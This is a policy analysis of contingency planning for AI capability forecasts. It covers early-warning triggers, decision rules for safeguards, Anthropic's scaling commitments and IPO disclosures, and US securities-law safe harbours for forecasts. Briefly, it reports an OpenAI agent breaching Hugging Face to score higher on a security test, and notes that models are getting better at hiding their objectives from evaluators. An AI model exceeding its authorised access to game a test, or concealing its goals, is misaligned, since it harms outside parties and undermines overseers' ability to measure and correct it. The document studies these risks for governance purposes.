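Some forecasts will be wrong even if the developer is well calibrated. In a contingency plan, the developer states in advance what it will do if capabilities arrive earlier or later than forecast. The EU Code requires developers to act before a foreseeable risk becomes unacceptable, but leaves them to work out how.

### The parts of a plan

A usable plan has five parts:

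- an early-warning sign, meaning a measurement that will look different if the forecast is wrong
- a named person who decides how to respond
- an action that the company has already agreed to take
- the lead time of that action
- a deadline for telling the regulator.

A company without a contingency plan has to improvise when its forecast proves wrong. In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A regulator can't plan around a pause that it learns about afterwards, even though pausing may have been the right decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc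 decisions to slow down".

The Code already covers part of who decides. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the controls work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A contingency plan also needs to name who can stop a training run when the chief executive can't be reached, including at weekends.

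The action needs to be equally specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that some frameworks include deleting a model's files, while others include only pausing development. The difference matters if the danger is theft, because a thief can still copy the files of a paused model.

Developers also can't rely on incident reporting to inform the regulator. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. And a model can cross a capability threshold months earlier than forecast without causing any incident.

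Humanitarian agencies have for years used plans that commit them in advance to act when a forecast passes a set trigger. In 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund agreed to a two-step plan for flood relief in Bangladesh. Agencies would get ready if a forecast about ten days ahead passed the first trigger, and the fund would release the money if a forecast about five days ahead passed the second. That July, the forecasts passed both triggers, and the fund released about $5.2 million before the flooding peaked. AI developers have a harder task. Flood forecasters have decades of river records, and relief agencies want to act when the trigger comes, whereas a developer whose plan requires it to stop training will have reasons to doubt the forecast.

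### A threshold reached six months early

In the running example, the developer expects task length to grow from 8 hours to the 64-hour threshold in 12 months. The security work takes nine months, and the developer starts it today.

Suppose that task length doubles every two months instead. It will reach 64 hours in month 6, three months before the security is ready. The developer could prepare for that case with a plan like this:

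| | First alarm | Second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 16 hours by month 2 (forecast: 11) | 32 hours by month 4 (forecast: 16) |
| Who decides | Head of security, or a named deputy | Chief executive, or a named deputy |
| Action | Repeat the tests; set up isolated servers | Train no model expected to pass 64 hours; move the best model to the isolated servers |
| Lead time | Six weeks | One week |
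| Notice to the AI Office | Within five business days | Within one business day |
| When it ends | Two further tests agree with the forecast | Outside testers approve the new security |

If each test has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true task length, a model exactly on forecast has about a one-in-four chance of falsely setting off the first alarm. That is acceptable because repeating tests and setting up servers is fairly cheap. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, the chance that both alarms are false is about 3%.

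By the second alarm, the case for holding back is strong even if progress returns to its old pace. A model at 32 hours in month 4 is only one doubling from the threshold. If that doubling takes four months, the model will cross the threshold in month 8, still before the security is ready.

The plan should also cover a capability that arrives later than forecast. If the best model is still at 30 hours in month 18, the developer should keep the security measures it has already completed and issue a new forecast. It should also check whether its tests still elicit the model's full capabilities, because weak elicitation would look the same as slow progress in the results.

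### When a small chance is enough

The developer in this plan orders the isolated servers only after the first alarm. Whether it should pay for them today depends on a rule that meteorologists use for decisions such as whether to salt a road before a possible frost:

prepare if the chance of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided

Suppose the servers cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the model crossed the threshold before the main security was ready. The trigger is a 5% probability of that happening ($50 million ÷ $1 billion), because the expected loss without the servers then equals their cost. At 20%, the expected loss is $200 million, so the servers are well worth their cost.

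A regulator can't tell from the median date whether the chance of crossing before the security is ready is above 5%. Suppose two developers both give a median of 12½ months, and their security will be ready in month 9. The first has the 80% range from the running example, 7½ to 20 months, and a 20% chance of crossing before month 9. The second has an 80% range of 11 to 14 months and a chance of roughly 0.1%. Only the first should buy the servers, but a regulator who saw just the medians would think both had 3½ months to spare.

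This calculation assumes that the developer must decide today, perhaps because the supplier is about to sell the servers to someone else. If the servers will still be available later, the developer can wait for more evidence. It needs to look ahead only as far as its next test plus the time to set up the servers, which is 3½ months in the example. The chance of a crossing within that time is about 0.5%, so the developer can wait for the first alarm. It can't wait on safeguards with long lead times, so it starts the nine-month security work immediately.

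### When the loss is catastrophic or disputed

People disagree widely about how much harm a stolen or misused model would do, but they can sometimes agree on an action anyway. If the chance of an early crossing is 20% and the servers cost 50, they are worth buying if they would prevent a loss of more than 50 ÷ 20% = 250. Someone who expects a loss of 1,000 and someone who expects 100,000 should both buy them.

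The rule is less useful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is 10 million, the trigger falls to 0.0005%. Nobody can forecast an AI capability that precisely, so the developer would have to take every precaution that might help, whatever its forecast. It can't afford all of them, so it could instead set a limit on the risk it will accept, as Campos and colleagues propose, and choose the precautions that reduce risk most for the money.

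The loss avoided is also smaller than the total loss if the safeguard is imperfect. If the isolated servers stopped only 30% of the harm, they would prevent a loss of 300, and the trigger would rise from 5% to about 17%.

Pausing training costs much more than setting up servers. Suppose a three-month pause costs 400 in lost sales and lost ground to competitors. The trigger is then 40%, so it makes sense to set up the servers at the first alarm and pause training only at the second. Anthropic would also count the harm of leaving less careful companies in the lead. That harm could be real, but a developer that wants to continue training has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

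A company may also count only its own share of the loss. If it would bear 100 of the 1,000 and the public the rest, its trigger for buying the servers would be 50 ÷ 100 = 50%, ten times the trigger that is best for everyone. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask developers what figures they used, or to set the trigger themselves.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

The closest that Anthropic comes to agreeing in advance when it will stop is a set of three commitments about competitors in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

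- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does.
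- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two specify an action, but the signs that trigger them are hard to observe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Although a developer can test its own model every two months, it can't test a rival's unreleased model.

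The first commitment may also rarely apply. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold because of models it expected to build, so it may soon have a highly capable model. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no other company is close.

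The default therefore matters a great deal. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections, which the company could lower if competitors did less. The new policy starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, the weaker protections now stay in place, whereas the stronger ones would have under the old policy. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but a regulator can't tell which.

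### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal-risk clauses excuse a developer because of the risks its competitors already impose. The reasoning behind them is sound in a narrow sense. If anyone can already download a model and learn from it how to build a weapon, adding a filter to a second model with the same knowledge will do little good.

But every company can make the same argument. If five developers each add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is almost 5% a year, yet each can correctly say that most of it comes from the other four.

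Developers have tried to limit the clause in different ways. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a very careless rival could still lower the standard a long way. If the rival's filter missed 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition with a filter that missed 50%.

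Anthropic relies more on disclosure and approval. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and cites its competitors' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain how much that comparison influenced its decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison was a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve it.

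Anthropic's clause has become broader. Williams and Freund recount that in 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

At a July 2026 meeting, the EU AI Office reserved such clauses for exceptional circumstances, but two CADE summaries of the meeting differ on what the clauses cover. The first describes developers that consider advancing capabilities in response to unsafe competitors. The second, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, describes changes to a developer's safety approach. A regulator should ask about both, because a company could respond to a rival by building faster, weakening its safeguards or doing both.

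The Office's position is sensible, but it depends on what counts as exceptional. Leading companies release new models every few months, so a rival's release is normal. A contingency plan could require more than a rival's release, such as outside evidence that the dangerous ability is already freely available and that the developer's safeguard would therefore prevent almost no harm.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

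Anthropic's policy gives no date for its next capability threshold, but its separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes close to giving one. The roadmap describes it as "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that the company's AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, but it gives no probability. A 5% chance and a 40% chance could both be plausible, and they require different amounts of preparation.

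Anthropic expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. It aims to automate investigations of attacks and to keep central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. But its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements that would make its models harder to steal or tamper with, has a target date of 1 July 2027. If the research capability arrives in January, much of that work could be finished up to six months after it. The Roadmap doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying a model in that case.

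The company can change these goals and logs the changes publicly. In May 2026, ten days before one deadline, it postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security by four and a half months. It said it had moved the staff and money to its broader security goal and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It considered the work "broadly achieved" by the new date, although it had put less effort into physical security than planned.

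Another goal ended less clearly. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the archive of the Roadmap, shows that the company planned to check by 1 October that its training and its models' behaviour matched its published principles for Claude. It did much of this but tested its methods less extensively than planned. On 19 October, it retired the goal in its current form while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best.

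Postponing the security project seems reasonable, since a firm deadline would have kept people on work that the company had begun to doubt. Readers can use the log to judge that for themselves. But a regulator can't rely on a safeguard being ready if the company may drop the goal after its target date has passed, so the plan also needs to cover what happens if the safeguard is late.

### The training delay of November 2026

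*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

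Delaying a training run by six weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because research continues during the delay and the company can start the later run with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project in which the median postponement is only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

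A contingency plan should give both the length of a pause and how much later the developer expects the threshold to arrive because of it. A six-week pause before training gives a company six more weeks to secure its servers, because the new model's files won't exist until training begins. But the same pause gives a government only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI.

Amodei also announced an experiment that could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four, if the company kept it up as AI took over more research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model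 and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the pause was real, asking if Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would now spend its computing power on improving them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. If Anthropic had published a training schedule and a condition for delaying it beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it had changed its plans.

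### Firm commitments and flexible plans

A firm commitment is easier for others to plan around, but it can force a company to build the wrong safeguard or to stop because of a faulty test. The dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was largely about whether any company would keep such a promise if its competitors did not pause.

Developers can make some parts of a contingency plan firm and leave others flexible. The choice of safeguard should stay flexible because they can't know today which security tools will work best against next year's attackers. They do know who will be in charge, how often they will test and how quickly they can email the AI Office. Those parts can be firm because they require few resources and don't depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that require few resources and that Anthropic could make alone, such as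 minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.

The decision to stop training is harder, because stopping is the most expensive part of the plan and the part a company will be most tempted to abandon. A developer could commit to pausing training of the stronger model at the second alarm unless the chief executive signs a decision to continue, with reasons, and sends it to the regulator within a day. The company could still respond to a false alarm or a reckless competitor, but it could not keep training simply by putting off the decision.

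## How US securities law treats company forecasts

If a capability forecast proves wrong, critics can hold it against the developer that published it. Managers of ordinary companies have had the same problem for decades with forecasts of sales and profits. Investors want these forecasts because managers know the business best, but managers who publish them risk a lawsuit when results disappoint and the share price falls.

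Until the 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, generally kept forecasts out of filings because it thought investors would trust them too much. It then reversed this policy, and in 1979 it adopted Rule 175, which protects a forecast in a filing unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or made it in bad faith. The rule helped companies only a little, because they could still spend years in court arguing over whether a forecast's basis was reasonable.

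The law firm note *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress* (Wiggin, 1996) reports that many companies were still avoiding forecasts in the mid-1990s and that many in Congress thought frivolous lawsuits were too common. Congress responded in 1995 with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability for a forecast made under stated conditions. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says the aim was to let companies that act in good faith share projections "without fear of open-ended liability".

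### The 1995 safe harbour

Congress defined forward-looking statements to include projections of revenue, profit and other financial items, plans for future operations or products, and statements about future economic performance. The definition also covers the assumptions behind any of these. A developer's forecast of when its models will reach a dangerous ability would fit the definition most easily as an assumption behind a product plan. It is less clear whether the definition covers such a forecast on its own.

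Investors who sue over a forward-looking statement lose if the company can use either of two main defences:

- **Meaningful caution.** The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and named important factors that could make the outcome differ materially.
- **No actual knowledge.** The investors can't prove that the executive who made or approved the statement knew it was false or misleading.

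Suppose the developer in the running example tells investors that it expects to reach a task length of 64 hours in 12 months. A warning that "actual results may differ because AI is uncertain" would probably not count as meaningful caution. The developer would do better to explain that the forecast assumes a doubling every four months, that recent models have improved faster, and that it has few long tasks to test on. If it gave only the vague warning, it could still win under the second defence, unless the investors proved that the executive privately expected to reach 64 hours in six months.

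The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action over a protected statement. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* also limits it to companies that already file regular public reports, people acting for them, outside reviewers they hire to speak on their behalf, and underwriters using the companies' information. An evaluator such as METR probably wouldn't qualify, because it publishes its own conclusions.

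Congress also excluded some statements, including those in audited financial statements and those made in connection with a takeover bid or an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors know least about a company at its IPO, when it also has the most to gain from overselling itself. A company going public can still rely on Rule 175 and on an older doctrine under which judges consider the warnings that accompany a forecast. But most companies leave numerical projections out of the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers.

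The exclusion affects what companies disclose. Around 2020, many young companies went public by merging with a listed shell company instead of holding an IPO. Their advisers often assumed that the safe harbour covered such mergers, and the companies published ambitious revenue projections for years ahead. The protection had led to more forecasts, but from the companies with the least evidence to support them. The SEC removed it for these mergers in 2024.

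### Warnings that failed

Baxter International, a medical products company, forecast that its revenue would grow by a low-teens percentage in 2002. When its results fell short that July, its shares dropped from $43 to $32 and investors sued. They alleged that Baxter had closed its lowest-cost plants and lost batches of a product to a sterility failure, but had not changed its forecast or warnings.

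In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss investors' case against Baxter, even though the company's warnings were specific to its business. Before the investors had seen Baxter's internal documents, the judges could not tell whether the company had named the main risks it faced when it made the forecast. Some lawyers feared that the ruling would make companies stop forecasting, but Paul Weiss, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, later found that this had not happened.

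The court held that a company must name the important factors but need not give their probabilities or disclose its assumptions, methods or confidence intervals. A developer could therefore satisfy the safe harbour without giving any of the percentiles in METR's template, so a regulator who wants them will have to ask for them explicitly.

American Express avoided liability for a forecast despite a vague warning. In May 2001 it forecast that losses on its high-yield bonds would be substantially lower for the rest of the year than in the first quarter. In July it announced a further charge of $826 million. Its warning that the high-yield sector might deteriorate had changed little after managers received new information about the bonds. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), another appeals court found the warning too vague to protect the company, but dismissed the case because the investors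 had not adequately alleged that executives knew the forecast was false.

Courts have also faulted companies for describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In its 2016 annual report, Facebook warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. An appeals court let investors sue over that warning in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dropped the case without ruling.

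AI developers often use the same kind of language. A company can fairly warn that "our tests may understate what a model can do" if it has not yet found such an error. Once it has found one, it should disclose the error and how large it was.

### What the SEC expects of a projection

The safe harbour determines who wins a lawsuit but gives companies little guidance on making useful forecasts. The SEC provides that guidance in Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure rules. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies to publish projections that have a reasonable basis and an appropriate format.

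A company can have a reasonable basis for a forecast without a long record of forecasting. An outside review may add support, but a company that includes one in a filing should disclose the reviewer's qualifications, the extent of the review and any relationship between the reviewer and the company. For each item it forecasts, management should give the most probable amount or the most reasonable range, and the range should not be too wide to be meaningful. The company may instead give several projections based on different assumptions.

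The SEC also warns against projecting only favourable items. A forecast of higher sales would generally mislead investors if the company left out the loss it expected to make on those sales. A developer could similarly mislead a regulator by forecasting when its new security measures will be ready without saying when it expects to have the model that needs them.

The SEC says companies should explain the assumptions that matter most and say whether they intend to update the projection. It also suggests that they consider reporting how accurate their earlier projections were, in a format that helps readers see why results differed from them. In 2024 it added that companies should clearly separate projections based on past results from those that are not. An AI developer doing the same would separate an extrapolation of measured task length from a guess about when models will begin to do original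 research.

This is close to what a good capability forecast needs. The one large gap is that the SEC doesn't ask for the probability that the outcome will fall inside the range. One company could see a 64% chance of the outcome falling inside its "most reasonable range" and another a 92% chance, as in the earlier example of two developers with identical beliefs.

### Trends, estimates and risk factors

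Companies do not have to publish projections, but Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires them to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. This description appears in the part of their reports where managers explain the results.

In 1989, the SEC set out a two-step test for whether a company must disclose a known trend or event. Managers first ask whether the trend or event is reasonably likely to occur. If they can't conclude that it isn't, they must assume it will occur and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely. The SEC has described "reasonably likely" as a lower standard than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote".

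An AI regulator could use the same test. The developer in the running example estimates a 20% chance of crossing its threshold before its security is ready. That chance is not remote, so the developer would have to assume an early crossing and describe the consequences, even if its median forecast was later. Anthropic treated doubt the same way in 2025, when it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

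Item 303 also covers critical accounting estimates, which are uncertain figures that can materially change a company's results. Where the information is material and reasonably available, the company must explain why the estimate is uncertain, how much it has changed, and how sensitive it is to the underlying assumptions. For example, a carmaker might expect warranty repairs to cost 2% of its $10 billion in sales, or $200 million. If the true share is 3%, the cost rises by $100 million. An AI developer could similarly report that its forecast of 12 months falls to nine if task length doubles every three months instead of every four. The rule shows that ordinary companies can disclose a simple sensitivity analysis every year.

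A separate rule, Item 105, requires companies to include a risk factor section that describes the material risks to investors in plain language under clear headings. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and companies that include them must put them at the end of the section. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 105 doesn't require probabilities, and companies usually write that something "may" or "could" happen.

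Investors can't always enforce these rules. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors accused a company of failing to discuss how new limits on shipping fuel would affect its oil storage business. The Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, even when Item 303 required the company to speak. They can sue if the silence makes something else the company said misleading, and the SEC can act in either case. But buyers can sue over a required fact left out of a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

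### Is there a duty to update?

Congress stated in the 1995 act that the safe harbour creates no duty to update a forecast. Courts disagree about whether other parts of securities law create one.

Courts agree more readily that a company must correct a statement it discovers was false when made than that it must update a forecast that was reasonable at the time but later went out of date. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejects a general duty to update such forecasts. The one in Philadelphia has rejected the duty for ordinary earnings forecasts but allows it in narrow circumstances. In 1997 the Philadelphia court let investors sue Quaker Oats over a guideline for how much debt it would carry. The company had published the guideline while it was negotiating to buy the drinks company Snapple, and the purchase pushed its debt far above that level.

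In Item 10(b), the SEC reminds companies to disclose material facts promptly and says this responsibility may apply when managers know that an earlier projection no longer has a reasonable basis. Quarterly and annual reports reduce the problem of outdated projections because a company has to describe its position again every three months.

Companies face the most pressure to update their disclosures during an offering. A registration statement must be accurate when it takes effect, so a company has to fix anything that has become misleading since it first filed. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By contrast, developers normally update a report on a leading model every six months under the EU Code.

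### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

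The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO prospectus are unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, six times the length at which the SEC requires a summary.

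In its S-1 risk factors, Anthropic warned that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic explained that its models write much of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which could make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents.

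These warnings name causes, and several are specific to Anthropic. The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote contain no probabilities or dates, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Reviewers disagree about how candid Anthropic was in its S-1. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both could be right. Most companies have no extinction risk to disclose, so even an understated disclosure could be the wildest so far.

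The clearest statements about future capabilities concern the research threshold, which Anthropic meets if AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Zinner compared successive versions of the wording.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI is speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
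| 2 November | First amendment | It has missed one in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold; no current model has been designated as over it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

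On 2 November, Anthropic replaced a warning that something might happen with an admission that it had happened. A careful lawyer would recommend that change after the Facebook case, although Anthropic has not explained its reasons. The admission was useful to investors because a company that has already missed one acceleration may miss another.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes another passage in that amendment. Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control. The article also cautions that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a company might want investors to believe its models will soon improve themselves.

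Anthropic's safety documents contain far more evidence about tests, safeguards and individual models than the prospectus does. But the company told investors first that it had met the threshold. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic has internal forecasts that might supply the rate and date missing from the filing. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders therefore can't examine the forecasts that might support the decision. The final wording also suggests more agreement than there was, since most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in mid-July.

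The threat of lawsuits may have led Anthropic to use franker wording in the prospectus. The timing fits, and the company was writing without the protection of the 1995 safe harbour. But it was also reviewing new evidence in those weeks, so the change could have other causes. At most, the episode suggests that liability can lead companies to disclose bad news, though the prospectus still gave no range, date or probability.

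### What could carry over to AI regulation

Several of these rules would work without investors. A regulator can require specific warnings, the most important assumptions, a sensitivity analysis and a comparison of past forecasts with results. It can also use the two-step test for known trends, under which a company must plan for an early crossing it can't rule out.

The actual-knowledge rule could also apply to capability forecasts, but enforcing it requires evidence of what executives believed. In a securities case, investors' lawyers can demand emails and internal forecasts if a judge lets the case proceed. The European Commission could get similar evidence through formal requests to developers. California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, but the law's reporting rules don't require developers to give the state their internal timelines for comparison with their public ones.

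Other parts of the system depend on lawsuits by investors who have lost money. A fall in the share price alerts them to a problem, helps to measure their loss and gives lawyers a reason to take the case. A forecast that puts a dangerous capability too far in the future may have no comparable effect. If a model crosses a threshold six months earlier than forecast and nobody misuses it, the public has been exposed to a risk but has no loss to sue over.

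Investors usually sue when a company has promised too much. They may even gain when a capability forecast is too slow, which is the error that matters most to a safety regulator. If a developer forecasts a powerful model for 2029 and has it in 2027, its shares may rise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. A shareholder could welcome acceleration that leaves a government unprepared, so securities lawsuits are a poor check on forecasts that are too slow.

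Securities law also covers harm to outsiders only where it matters to investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) finds that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A separate document would help, but it would need to say when the company expects these risks to arise and what safeguards it plans, rather than only list what "could" happen.

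### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

Existing proposals to limit AI developers' liability mostly cover lawsuits over harm rather than lawsuits over forecasts. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would shield developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish technical information about their models and keep it up to date. California's SB 813, as first written, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their models.

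Both bills offer protection in exchange for openness or outside review, and both have weaknesses. Under the RISE Act, a company could keep damaging information secret and accept the risk of being sued. The professionals would also carry more of the liability for errors in a system they can't inspect. Under SB 813, developers might look for the most lenient certifier. Any safe harbour can also leave someone hurt by a model to bear the cost because the company completed the required paperwork.

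A safe harbour limited to forecasts would take less away from victims, because it would protect a developer only from penalties for getting the date wrong. The developer could still be liable for what its model did. California's SB 53 already offers a similar protection, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception is closer to the SEC's Rule 175 than to the 1995 safe harbour.

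The difference would matter in a case like American Express's, where the company escaped liability because the investors could not show that its executives knew the truth. If AI law adopted the same standard, a developer could protect itself by not examining its own test results too closely. Under SB 53, a developer should also have to show that its forecast was reasonable, which is a better rule when the people at risk never chose to invest in the company.

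In February 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested going further in the companies' favour. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that his ideas for shorter disclosures included protecting companies from shareholder lawsuits for not reporting how highly publicised events affect them. Investors can read about such an event in the news, but often only the company knows how it will affect its plans. For example, if a developer's rival announced a breakthrough in training methods, the news would be public, but only the developer could tell a regulator that it had brought its own forecast forward by a year.

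## What research on financial guidance shows about points and ranges

American securities law protects company forecasts in almost any form, so managers can choose how much uncertainty to show. Researchers can compare decades of these forecasts with results, but nobody has a similar record for AI capabilities.

Companies call their forecasts guidance. The most studied kind concerns earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?*, list four forms of guidance. A company that expects to earn $3 a share could give:

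- a point, such as "$3.00"
- a range, such as "$2.90 to $3.10"
- a minimum or maximum, such as "at least $2.90"
- words alone, such as "slightly more than last year".

Ranges made up only 6.8% of the forecasts in a sample from 1979 to 1987, but reached 40% in 2000 and 82% in 2004. *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) cites more recent research finding that roughly 80% of companies that give guidance use a range. IndustryWeek's *Financials -- Guiding Less* describes a survey from the mid-2000s in which only 5% of the companies giving guidance estimated a specific figure for earnings per share. The National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body, now advises against both single points and unreasonably narrow ranges. IR Impact's *NIRI updates earnings guidance policy to focus on long term* (2018) reports that the institute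 wants investors to see how variable a business is.

Call and colleagues surveyed 357 managers at US-listed companies in June 2021, most of them investor relations officers or finance chiefs. About 84% worked for companies that gave guidance. Of those companies, 81% gave it for the year, 44% for the quarter and 30% for several years ahead, while 64% forecast sales and 46% forecast earnings per share. Fewer than one in ten of the managers contacted replied. Their companies were larger and more likely to give guidance than the rest, so guidance is probably less common among US-listed companies than in this sample.

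### How width affects readers

Companies in uncertain businesses use ranges more often, and they widen them as uncertainty grows, so readers can use the width of a range to judge how uncertain a company is. Analysts, who publish their own earnings forecasts for investors, revise them more after precise guidance. The evidence is mixed on whether share prices also react more.

Ciconte and colleagues describe two experiments, from 1999 and 2006, that tested the effect of a forecast's width. In these experiments, some participants saw a point forecast and others saw a range with the same midpoint. The researchers told participants that the company's past forecasts had not tended to be too high or too low. The precision of the forecast affected how confident participants were in the earnings estimate.

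This design separates the effect of the range's width from everything else in a company's announcement. But it also leaves out a problem readers face in practice, since managers may deliberately set the whole range too low.

### Where managers put the range

Ciconte and colleagues looked for this bias in quarterly guidance from 1996 to 2010. If managers centre their ranges on what they expect, about half of the results should fall above the midpoint. Instead, 41% were above the top of the range and another 16% were exactly at the top. From 1996 to 2001 the typical result was at the midpoint, but from 2002 to 2010 it was at the upper end.

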